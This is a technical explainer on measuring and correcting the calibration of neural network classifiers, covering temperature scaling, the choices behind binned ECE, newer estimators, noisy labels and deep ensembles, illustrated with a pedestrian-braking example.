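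This is also a limitation, because a network that ranks "vehicle" above "pedestrian" for a picture of a pedestrian will do so at every temperature. Temperature scaling can still change what the car does, since the braking rule compares the pedestrian probability with a threshold and ignores the predicted class. With two classes, T = 2 replaces the odds by their square root. A pedestrian probability of 0.0005 means odds of 1 to 1,999, which become about 1 to 45, or a probability of 0.022. The car now brakes where it would have driven on before the correction. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often pedestrians appear in such images, and a T fitted mostly to ordinary cases may well be wrong for them. A single T can't suit every group of images. If the accuracy in the second row of the table were 99%, that half would need T = 1 while the other half still needed T = 2.

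Temperature scaling also needs labelled images that resemble those the network will process in use. Guo and colleagues assume this resemblance. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested the method without it by fitting T on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applying it to copies with added fog, snow, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity. For EVA, a network from the early 2020s, ECE was 1.8 points higher with temperature scaling than without it at the fourth level, and 3.4 points higher at the fifth.

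### Newer networks can be underconfident

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which are not built on convolutions, the small sliding filters used in a ResNet. Within a family, larger models tended to have a somewhat higher ECE on ordinary images, but in most families they had a lower ECE on heavily corrupted ones.

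The paper points to architecture as a major cause of the differences between model families, mainly by ruling out alternatives. Neither size alone nor the amount of pretraining data (the images a model learns from before its final training) could explain the differences. One ResNet-based model had an ECE of 1.85% after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. These findings are reasonable evidence against those two explanations but weaker evidence for architecture, because the families also differ in how their developers trained them.

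Hekler and colleagues compared three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older designs, including a Vision Transformer, and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 9.4%, while the Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively. An engineer who assumed that every modern network is overconfident would have lowered ConvNeXt's confidence when it needed to be raised.

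As the corruptions became more severe, the newer networks' ECE fell even though they made more mistakes. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and here that offset the networks' initial underconfidence. A falling ECE therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is becoming more reliable.

Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but they also retrained some of the networks on four kinds of medical image and corrupted one kind, close-ups of skin lesions. On the corrupted images, calibration again got worse as errors increased, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from training, especially pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, rather than the architecture. On all four kinds of medical image, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, the opposite of what the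 2021 results might suggest. It seems unsafe to assume that a design well calibrated on ImageNet will also be well calibrated on road scenes.

Accuracy can also matter more than differences in calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two models, giving each a fixed penalty for every mistake and another for every case it declined to answer. One model's error rate was 8 points lower, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. This more accurate model had the lower total penalty at every ratio of the two penalties they tried, as long as the classifier declined no more than about 70% of cases. However, every mistake carried the same penalty, whereas some mistakes are worse than others in the braking decision.

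### Later work on causes

Overfitting is still the usual explanation for overconfidence, but researchers haven't settled the matter. *h-calibration* (2025) describes the link between the two as "hypothesised or empirically observed", and *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) attributes much of the overconfidence to excessive training of the final classifying layer.

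Much simpler models can also be overconfident. Bai and colleagues prove that logistic regression, a two-class method, is overconfident at every confidence level, even when its assumptions are exactly right and it has many more examples than parameters. The calibration error is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The fitted weights point in a slightly wrong direction, so cases with the same fitted score have different true scores, and their true probabilities average closer to one half than the fitted probability. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and no penalty on the weights. Bai and colleagues note that such a penalty generally reduces the error.

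Other researchers look at the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. Where it is high, a small change to the weights raises the loss sharply. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to avoid such places. At each step it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the update there, and applies that update to the original weights. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that this works like an added penalty on extreme probabilities, which is stronger late in training, when overconfidence would otherwise build up.

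In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) measured ECE and curvature throughout the training of small networks on CIFAR-10, using five training methods. On the training images the two rose and fell together, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.92. On test images the correlation was at least 0.96 for three of the methods, but only 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon, two other ways of computing the weight updates.

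Their explanation uses the margin m, the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. A negative margin means a mistake. With K classes,

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; (K-1) \times \text{mean of } e^{-m},$$

and the same mean limits curvature, provided that small changes to the weights don't move the logits too much. The paper's general version uses the smallest margin within a small distance of each image, which makes the limit looser.

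This limit is of little use for test images. Each mistake adds at least 1 to the sum used to compute the mean, so with ten classes the right-hand side exceeds 1 once more than one image in nine is wrong. ECE can't exceed 1, so beyond that point the limit is uninformative. The larger networks in the paper's experiments misclassified 15% to 25% of test images.

The link is much stronger on training images that the network classifies perfectly, but there ECE measures underconfidence instead of overconfidence. Accuracy is 100% in every bin, so ECE equals 1 minus the mean confidence. ECE shrinks as the network becomes more certain, but that certainty can make the network overconfident on new images. Muon is the clearest case, with a training ECE near zero and severe overconfidence on test images.

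Morosini and colleagues also propose a remedy, CalMO, which adds terms to the training loss that discourage the network from changing its prediction when the image changes slightly. In a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, it reduced test ECE from 6.5% to 1.9% with Muon and from 8.1% to 5.6% with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without reducing accuracy. With SAM, ECE was already 2.0% and fell only to 1.7%. SAM's low ECE without CalMO supports Tan and colleagues' case for it, although the SAM network was also about 10 points more accurate than the one trained with ordinary gradient descent, so its better calibration may partly reflect fewer mistakes. All these networks are small, and measuring curvature during training takes too much computation to repeat easily on large ones.

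## The same predictions scored with different bins

Guo and colleagues scored the 110-layer network with 15 bins. The definition of ECE doesn't require this number, and a different choice can give a very different result for the same predictions. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that anyone who measures calibration has several other choices to make:

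- whether the bins have equal width or hold equal numbers of predictions
- whether to score only the predicted class or the probabilities of all classes
- whether to pool the classes or bin each one separately
- whether to leave out very small probabilities
- whether to average absolute gaps or squared ones

With two options for each, there are 32 possible measures even before anyone picks a number of bins.

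### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a classifier makes half its predictions with confidence 0.92 and gets all of them right. It makes the other half with confidence 0.98 and gets 90% of them right. The gap is 0.08 in both halves, so the true calibration error is 0.08. But ten equal-width bins put both halves into the bin from 0.9 to 1, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. With 15 bins, a boundary at 0.933 separates the halves, and the ECE is 0.08. If the 0.92 predictions are all "pedestrian" and the 0.98 predictions are all "no pedestrian", binning each predicted class separately also gives an ECE of 0.08.

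| Way of scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Average gap (one bin) | 0 |
| 10 equal-width bins | 0 |
| 15 equal-width bins | 0.08 |
| 2 equal-count bins | 0.08 |
| 10 equal-width bins for each predicted class | 0.08 |

This classifier's "no pedestrian" predictions are wrong five times as often as their confidence implies, and two of the five scores do not reflect this at all.

Nixon and colleagues give a more extreme example, with 450 wrong predictions at confidence 0.52 and 550 correct ones at 0.58. When all 1,000 fall into one bin, the ECE is 0.003, although the true calibration error is about 0.47.

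Splitting a bin can't reduce ECE, so with unlimited data the remedy for cancellation would be to use more and more bins.

### Noise that looks like miscalibration

With a finite test set, more bins mean fewer predictions in each, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier then shows gaps. If its accuracy in a bin of n predictions is a, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

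The second square root is the standard deviation of the fraction of correct answers, and the first (about 0.8) converts it to an average absolute deviation. With an accuracy of 0.9 and 100 predictions per bin, the ECE is about 0.024 even though the true value is zero. With 10,000 per bin, it is about 0.0024. Averaging over many bins doesn't remove this error because ECE takes absolute values, so every bin adds a positive amount. A test set of 10,000 predictions gives an ECE of about 0.008 with ten equal-count bins and 0.024 with a hundred.

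Noise adds much less to the measured gap when the real gap is large. If confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.05 in bins of 100 predictions, the measured gap averages 0.051. A correction that removed the whole gap would lower the measured ECE from 0.051 to 0.024, which is only about half of the real improvement.

In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner derive the same pattern from an approximation to the ECE estimate. The estimate falls as the test set grows, and it falls fastest for well-calibrated models. When they recalibrated networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the improvement measured with each of the common calibration estimators depended on the size of the test set.

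The number of bins is therefore a compromise. Chatterjee and Barber cite a recommendation to make it proportional to the cube root of the number of predictions, which suggests around 10 bins for 1,000 predictions and 22 for 10,000. But the best number depends on how quickly the gap changes with confidence, which nobody knows in advance.

### Equal-count bins, other classes and squared gaps

Most of a typical network's predictions have confidence close to 1, so with equal-width bins, one or two crowded bins usually determine most of the ECE. Equal-count bins are narrow where predictions are common. In the earlier braking example, with pedestrian probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.0045, ten equal-width bins gave an error of zero, but two equal-count bins give the correct 0.002.

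Where predictions are rare, equal-count bins have the opposite problem. If only 1% of predictions have confidence below 0.7, the lowest of ten equal-count bins mixes them with nine times as many predictions that have confidence of 0.7 or higher.

Scoring the probabilities of all classes changes the scale of the result. Each image's probabilities add up to 1 and it has one true class, so the binned errors of the K classes add up to at most 2 and their average is at most 2/K. Even a terrible classifier therefore can't score above 0.02 on CIFAR-100 or 0.002 on ImageNet, so this average isn't comparable with an ordinary ECE.

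With many classes, most of the predicted probabilities are tiny and can outweigh the rest in the calibration score. Nixon and colleagues therefore consider leaving out probabilities below a cutoff such as 0.01. This would be a serious mistake for the braking decision. The car drives on only when the pedestrian probability is below about 0.001, so the cutoff would remove every case in which it drives on. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that when events are rare, the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 may matter more than differences in the middle of the range.

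Including every class still doesn't guarantee full calibration. Gruber and Buettner prove that a classifier can have zero ECE and zero class-by-class calibration error while its whole probability vector is far from the true frequencies.

Averaging squared gaps instead of absolute ones can change which of two classifiers scores better. Suppose classifier A has a gap of 0.05 on every prediction, while B has a gap of 0.5 on 4% of predictions and none on the rest. B has the lower ECE, 0.02 against 0.05. If we instead average the squared gaps and take the square root, A still scores 0.05 but B scores 0.10. Squaring seems better for someone worried about rare, large errors, though it still ignores how much harm each one does.

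### How much the choices changed published comparisons

Nixon and colleagues corrected probabilities with two versions of histogram binning, an ordinary one that pools all classes and another that bins each class separately. On ImageNet, the two versions and two ways of measuring the error gave these results:

| Measure | Before | Pooled histogram binning | Class-by-class histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
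| ECE | 0.0669 | 0.0147 | 0.0831 |
| ECE computed class by class | 0.2237 | 0.1810 | 0.1561 |

Pooled histogram binning reduced ECE by 78% but reduced the class-by-class error by only 19%. The class-by-class version increased ECE but had the lowest class-by-class error of the three methods. Each method did best on the measure most similar to it, so ECE is a poor way to evaluate a method designed to reduce ECE.

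However, the class-by-class figures are probably very noisy, because ImageNet's usual test set has only 50 images per class. If 50 predictions are spread over five bins and are right three quarters of the time, chance alone gives a calibration error of about 0.11. The true improvement may therefore have been larger than 19%.

They also ranked eight recalibration methods for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under all 32 measures. Temperature scaling ranked first under ordinary ECE but fifth when they changed only the binning, to equal-count bins. When they scored each class separately in equal-width bins, class-by-class histogram binning ranked first using absolute gaps and last using squared gaps.

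Another comparison varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and tested whether each measure still ranked the methods in the same order. The average correlation between rankings was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Equal-count bins gave more stable rankings, but 0.59 is still low, and many papers barely discuss their choice of bin number.

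Nixon and colleagues recommend using bins with equal numbers of predictions, scoring each class separately, and squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The evidence for squaring is mixed. On CIFAR-10, measures with squared gaps agreed better with the other measures than those with unsquared gaps did (0.60 against 0.43), but their rankings were less stable when the number of bins changed (0.43 against 0.54).

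### Debiased estimates and confidence intervals

Noise is easier to remove from squared gaps than from absolute ones. Let a prediction's error e be 1 minus its confidence if it is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A bin's squared gap is the average of $e_a e_b$ over all pairs of predictions in the bin, including each prediction paired with itself. These self-pairs are never negative, and they cause the bias. The debiased estimate leaves them out:

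$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} e_a e_b.$$

For 100 calibrated predictions with confidence 0.9, the ordinary squared gap between confidence and accuracy averages 0.0009, while the debiased one averages zero. Debiasing doesn't stop overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin from offsetting each other.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, construct confidence intervals around this estimate, which they average over the bins before taking the square root. For their own 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the error was 20.3% (90% interval 19.5% to 21.1%). Temperature scaling reduced it to 5.8% (4.9% to 6.6%), so the network was still clearly miscalibrated.

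Intervals also show which differences between methods are reliable. For a 40-layer DenseNet, another convolutional design, temperature scaling gave an interval from 4.3% to 6.0%. Training with focal loss, a variant of log loss that gives easy examples less weight, gave 6.8% to 8.4%, which is clearly worse. A third method, which adds a calibration penalty to the training loss, gave 4.6% to 6.4%. This interval overlaps too much with the one for temperature scaling to rank the two methods.

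The intervals are guaranteed to contain the true calibration error about 90% of the time once the test set is large enough. This guarantee assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes gradually with confidence, that every level of confidence occurs, and that the bins become narrower and hold more predictions as the test set grows.

Many researchers instead use the bootstrap, which draws new test sets from the original one with replacement and recomputes the error each time. In simulations by Sun and colleagues with 100 predictions, bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than intended when the error was small, probably because a resampled test set contains duplicates, so some predictions are again paired with themselves. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration because it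 excludes zero, while Sun and colleagues' own method gave an interval from 0 to 8.3%.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model's provider could use an interval containing zero to argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. This would be weak support for using the model in a car, because the Alzheimer's interval also includes an error of 8%, and such intervals are easy to get with a small test set.

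Gruber and Buettner offer a way to measure the improvement from recalibration that doesn't use bins. Temperature scaling is reversible, so it loses no information and leaves the refinement part of the Brier score unchanged. Any change in the score therefore comes from its calibration part. The average decrease in Brier score after recalibration is an unbiased estimate of the improvement, for any size of test set. The method doesn't measure how much miscalibration remains, and it doesn't work for histogram binning, which gives many different predictions the same probability.

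### Estimates without bins

Kernel estimators replace bins with weighted averages in which closer predictions count more. This avoids sharp boundaries but requires a bandwidth, which determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. Smooth ECE chooses the bandwidth automatically. Its value is related to the distance between the forecasts and the nearest calibrated ones, and that distance can differ from the ordinary calibration error.

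Binning amounts to fitting a correction to the test data and then measuring, on the same data, how far the correction moves the predictions. Noise makes the correction look larger than it should be. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead fits the correction on four fifths of the test data, evaluates it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been used for evaluation.

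For a two-class problem, let p be the stated probability, y the outcome (1 or 0), and s the direction in which the correction moves p (+1 for up, −1 for down). The estimate of the absolute calibration error is the average of

$$s\,(y - p).$$

If the correction always moves p in the right direction, this average equals the true error, apart from sampling noise. In the example with confidences of 0.92 and 0.98, the right direction is up for 0.92 and down for 0.98, and each half contributes 0.08. When the correction moves p in the wrong direction, the gap counts negatively, so such mistakes can only lower the estimate on average.

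The expected value of V-ECE therefore never exceeds the true error, no matter how the gap varies with p, as long as the test cases are independent. This guarantee applies before negative estimates are rounded up to zero, and a single estimate can still be too high by chance.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-class and 168 multi-class classifiers for tabular data. To calculate each classifier's true error, they drew new labels from known probabilities modelled on the real outcomes. In the typical case, V-ECE recovered 84% of the absolute error with two classes and 72% with more. It was the most accurate of the five multi-class estimators. With two classes and absolute gaps, its default version was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-count bins. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of these two-class tests, while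 the versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%.

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE, which multiplies the errors of neighbouring predictions, can detect gaps that change too quickly for a few bins to show. Its expected value falls short of the true average squared gap by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls as p goes from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the gap switches between +0.2 and −0.2 over 25 cycles. Ten bins can detect at most 40% of the average squared gap, even with unlimited data, whereas rankECE with 10,000 predictions detects at least 94% of it on average.

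However, rankECE is noisier than the debiased estimate because it uses only neighbouring pairs, while the debiased estimate uses every pair in a bin. For 10,000 calibrated predictions with confidence near 0.9, chance alone pushes rankECE above 0.0015 about 5% of the time, and a constant gap of 0.04 would give that same value. With ten equal-count bins, the debiased estimate exceeds about 0.00008 equally often, which is equivalent to a gap of 0.009. When the gap varies smoothly, as it usually does, a debiased estimate with a few bins should therefore detect smaller errors than rankECE.

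All of these methods treat the test cases as independent, which neighbouring video frames are not.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Better estimators don't help if the labels are wrong. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, analyse two-class problems in which annotators make mistakes. If an annotator marks a pedestrian with probability b when there is one and with probability a when there isn't, a true frequency q shows up in the labels as

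$$a + (b - a)\,q.$$

Suppose annotators miss 10% of pedestrians and mark a pedestrian in 1% of empty images, so that b = 0.9 and a = 0.01. A true frequency of 0.9 then appears as 0.81, so a perfectly calibrated classifier looks overconfident. A true frequency of 0.001 appears as 0.011, about eleven times the true value, and adding more images doesn't reduce these errors.

A majority vote among three such annotators reduces labeling errors if their mistakes are independent, but a true frequency of 0.001 is still measured as about 0.0013. This difference matters for the braking decision, where the threshold is about 0.001.

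If a and b are known, Hanada and Futami replace each label A, which is 1 or 0, with (A − a)/(b − a). These corrected labels have the right average and can be used to compute a binned ECE. If a and b are unknown, the two estimate a and b from the agreement among annotators. This usually takes at least three annotators, but two are enough if the images fall into groups with different shares of pedestrians.

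The method assumes that annotators' error rates depend only on the true class, and that their mistakes are otherwise independent. Both assumptions are doubtful for road images, because a distant pedestrian at dusk is hard for every annotator and the classifier to recognize. Even if the assumptions hold, an error of 0.001 in the estimate of *a* shifts the corrected frequency by about as much as the braking threshold.

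Recalibrating with wrong labels can also make calibration worse. Hanada and Futami simulated annotators' mistakes on US census data about income. Histogram binning fitted to the averaged noisy labels raised the true ECE from 6.6% to 9.2%, whereas fitting it to corrected labels lowered the true ECE to 0.8%.

They found a similar reversal with real mistakes when telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs, which three extra people had each labelled. Recalibrating to the average of those people's labels improved ECE measured with the averaged labels but worsened ECE measured with the dataset's original labels, while the corrected version did the opposite.

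### When binned ECE is good enough

Binned ECE is easy to compute and explain, and its bins show where the classifier is overconfident. V-ECE can separate overconfidence from underconfidence, but neither V-ECE nor rankECE gives engineers a table they can read bin by bin. The tie between V-ECE and 15 equal-count bins is also a good reason to keep the simpler method in two-class problems.

A large ECE on a large test set is strong evidence of miscalibration. The 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained had an ECE of 16.53% on 10,000 photographs. With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated network of the same accuracy would have an average ECE of at most about 1.4%, so noise can't explain the result. Cancellation can't explain it either, because it only lowers ECE.

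The ECE of 1.26% after temperature scaling is much harder to interpret, because noise alone could produce a value of that size. It could also hide errors that cancel each other out. The correction clearly helped, but we can't tell from this number whether the remaining error is 1% or zero, or whether a method that reaches 1.3% is better than one that reaches 1.5%.

### What a report of ECE should state

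A reader can interpret an ECE figure only if the report also gives:

- the probabilities it covers (the predicted class, one event such as "pedestrian", or all classes) and whether it pools the classes
- the number and type of bins, and any cutoff for small probabilities
- whether the gaps are absolute or squared, and whether the figure is a square root
- the number of test cases, and how many of them are independent
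- a confidence interval, or the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get by chance
- the source of the labels and an estimate of how often they are wrong
- any recalibration, with the data and the measure used to fit it

You can easily simulate the chance level by keeping the classifier's confidences, marking each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, computing the ECE, and repeating the last two steps a few hundred times.

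An adequate statement for the corrected ResNet would be: "The ECE of the predicted class is 1.26%, computed from absolute gaps in 15 equal-width bins on 10,000 test photographs. We used the dataset's own labels and did not measure their error rate. We fitted the temperature by log loss on 5,000 other photographs. An ECE of up to about 1.4% would be expected by chance."

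## Several networks averaged into one prediction

Temperature scaling corrects the confidence of one trained network. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, called members, that are trained separately on the same task. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses a typical ensemble of five 18-layer ResNets that differ only in their random seeds. The seed determines a network's initial weights and usually the order of its training images. Training can end in many different solutions, so the members make partly different mistakes.

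Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, identify the initial weights as the main source of differences between ensemble members. Training each member on its own random sample of the training data also makes them differ, but this often hurts deep networks because each member has less to learn from.

If member m gives an image the probability vector $p^{(m)}$, an ensemble of M members gives it

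$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}.$$

The ensemble predicts the class with the largest averaged probability, and that probability is its confidence.

### Less confidence and more accuracy

Suppose three networks in an ensemble give an image probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Their confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.80. The average of the three vectors is (0.67, 0.33), so the ensemble predicts "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.67. This is lower than 0.80 because the third network favors "no pedestrian" and contributes only 0.3 to the average for "pedestrian".

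An ensemble's confidence can never be higher than its members' mean confidence. No member can give the ensemble's predicted class more than its own largest probability, and therefore

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_k^{(m)}.$$

When all members predict the same class, the confidence of their averaged prediction equals their mean confidence. For example, two members that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) have a mean confidence of 0.75, and their average, (0.75, 0.25), has the same confidence. Averaging lowers confidence only on images where the members disagree about the class.

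The effect on the average gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) follows directly. Let $\bar{g}$ be the mean of the members' average gaps, L the confidence lost by averaging, and G the ensemble's accuracy minus the members' mean accuracy. Then

$$g_{\text{ensemble}} = \bar{g} - L - G.$$

Averaging never raises confidence above the members' mean, and it usually raises accuracy because members can outvote each other's mistakes. This improves calibration when the members are overconfident, but it can make the ensemble underconfident when they are already calibrated. Suppose the members have a mean confidence of 90% and a mean accuracy of 80%, and averaging changes these to 86% and 84%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 10 points to 2. If the members had been calibrated, with both figures at 80%, the same changes would give the ensemble a confidence of 76% and an accuracy of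 84%, making it underconfident by 8 points.

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) proves a theorem that follows from this formula. If the members and the ensemble all have an average gap of zero, then G equals −L, so the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. If the members have no average gap but the ensemble is more accurate than they are on average, the ensemble must be underconfident.

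### Two clues for the same pedestrian

Averaging can also damage calibration when accuracy stays the same. Suppose member A responds to one visual clue and member B to another, and four groups of images are equally common:

| Images | Member A | Member B | Average | True frequency of pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clues | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| A's clue only | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
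| B's clue only | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither clue | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both members are perfectly calibrated. For example, the images that A gives 0.7 come from the first two rows, where pedestrians appear in 90% and 50% of images, or 70% overall. But the members' average is underconfident in the first and last rows, and its ECE is 0.1. Two members that agree for different reasons are better evidence than either one alone, but an average can't reflect this because it can't fall outside the range of their probabilities.

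Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove that something similar happens in every two-class problem. Their measure compares the squared error of a stated probability p with the squared error one would expect if p were correct:

$$D = \text{mean of } \big[(y - p)^2 - p(1 - p)\big],$$

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. D is zero for a calibrated classifier and tends to be negative for an underconfident one. For an ensemble,

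$$D_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_m - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} \text{mean of } \big(p^{(i)} - p^{(j)}\big)^2.$$

In the example, D is zero for both members and −0.04 for their average. The average of calibrated members is always miscalibrated unless their predictions are identical, and D gets lower the more those predictions differ.

Temperature scaling can still recover calibrated probabilities from the averages in the table. With T = 0.39, it turns 0.7 into 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.1, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The calibrated ensemble separates cases that neither member could separate alone.

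### Recalibrating before or after averaging

The example suggests fitting the temperature after averaging, because recalibrating each member first would have changed nothing. Rahaman and Thiery compared fitting before and after averaging on CIFAR-100, using ResNets trained on the full training set. The rows for one network are averages over the members.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
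|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| One network, recalibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Ensemble of recalibrated members | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble, recalibrated after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Recalibrating the members before averaging them more than doubled the ensemble's ECE, from 5.9% to 13.2%. The gap formula explains much of this increase. The recalibrated members' average gap can't have been above their ECE of 2.1 points, and averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 points. The ensemble's gap was therefore at most −5.5 points before any loss of confidence.

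By the same arithmetic, the ordinary ensemble's average gap was at most 9.8 − 7.6 = 2.2 points, so its ECE could be 5.9% only if it was already underconfident in some bins. Averaging apparently overcorrected the members' overconfidence. This fits with Rahaman and Thiery also having found that the best temperature for the averaged predictions was below 1 in all their experiments.

ECE also ranks a single recalibrated network above every ensemble in the table, although that network makes about a third more mistakes. Log loss and the Brier score both put the recalibrated ensemble first, which seems the better ranking for almost any use.

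Wu and Gales ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-100 with several network designs and ten members per ensemble, splitting the photographs as Guo and colleagues did. When they set the temperature to suit the members, the ensemble was underconfident for every design they plotted. The best temperature for the ensemble was always lower than the best one for its members.

| Design of the ten members | Accuracy | ECE, no correction | ECE, one temperature after averaging | ECE, six temperatures after averaging |
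|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49.2% | 11.6% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | 81.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet, 121 layers | 82.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 83.5% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The last column uses a different temperature for each of six ranges of confidence. The evidence is weak for Wu and Gales's conclusion that this works best. With 15 bins, chance alone could give the three more accurate ensembles an ECE of up to about 1.2%, and six temperatures were no better than one for LeNet and the 121-layer DenseNet. Wu and Gales also chose the temperatures to minimize ECE instead of log loss. For the 100-layer DenseNet, a single temperature chosen this way reduced ECE but raised log loss from 0.670 to 0.685, so the correction made the probabilities worse by a proper scoring rule.

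They also combined all four designs, with weights that gave the Wide ResNets about half the total. The combined prediction was slightly underconfident, even though they had already calibrated each design's ensemble. Rescaling it with one more temperature reduced its ECE from 2.2% to 1.2%.

A newer comparison by Fredsgaard and Schmidt mostly supports fitting the temperature to the ensemble as a whole. They used one temperature for all members, chosen to minimize the log loss of the averaged prediction. This works about as well as applying a temperature after averaging. An ensemble of four small Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.9% without correction, 1.2% after they recalibrated each member separately, and 0.6% with the shared temperature. For an ensemble of eight networks that sort news articles into four topics, the figures were 2.0%, 3.6% and 2.0%.

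On a dataset of chemical compounds, both corrections made calibration worse. With 10% of the data reserved for fitting, ECE rose from 3.4% to 6.5% with separate temperatures and to 4.7% with a shared one. However, the validation set was small, and the test set contained only 822 compounds, few enough that chance alone can give an ECE of around 3%.

If members can be overconfident without harming the ensemble, there is less reason to regularize each one during training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained the CIFAR-10 networks without weight decay. The members' ECE averaged 5.8%, but the ensemble's was 1.8%. For the news articles, the same change gave 10.3% for the members and 2.9% for the ensemble. The ensembles still did better with some weight decay, though the best amount was often less than for a single network.

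In another experiment, all members stopped training when the ensemble's validation loss stopped improving, instead of each stopping at its own best point. The members trained longer and became less well calibrated individually. The ensemble's error rate and log loss improved on all four tasks, its ECE improved on three, and temperature scaling then gave no significant further benefit.

### Members that are already underconfident

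Some training methods reduce confidence on purpose. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of two images. A blend of 70% cat and 30% ship has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 ship", so the network learns to give less extreme probabilities. This can improve the calibration of a single overconfident network. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, tested what happens when such networks form an ensemble. Each of their deep ensembles averaged four 28-layer Wide ResNets:

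| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.7% | 0.78% | 82.7% | 2.1% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 6.15% | 83.9% | 9.42% |
| CAMixup | 97.0% | 1.92% | 83.7% | 5.22% |
| AugMix | 97.4% | 0.59% | 84.2% | 5.13% |

Mixup made the ensembles slightly more accurate but much less confident than their accuracy justified. The CIFAR-10 ensemble was right 97% of the time, and if nearly all of its 6.15% expected calibration error came from underconfidence, its mean confidence was about 91%. Large amounts of label smoothing, which moves part of each label's probability to the other classes, had a similar effect.

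Wen and colleagues propose a partial remedy called CAMixup. After each pass through the training data, it compares accuracy with confidence for every class, then applies Mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. In practice, these were mostly hard classes such as cats and dogs. Wen and colleagues also argue that AugMix can be used in an ensemble without causing underconfidence, because it distorts the images but doesn't change their labels. Their CIFAR-10 result supports this. On CIFAR-100, however, the AugMix ensemble's ECE was more than twice that of the ordinary one, so unchanged labels don't seem to be enough.

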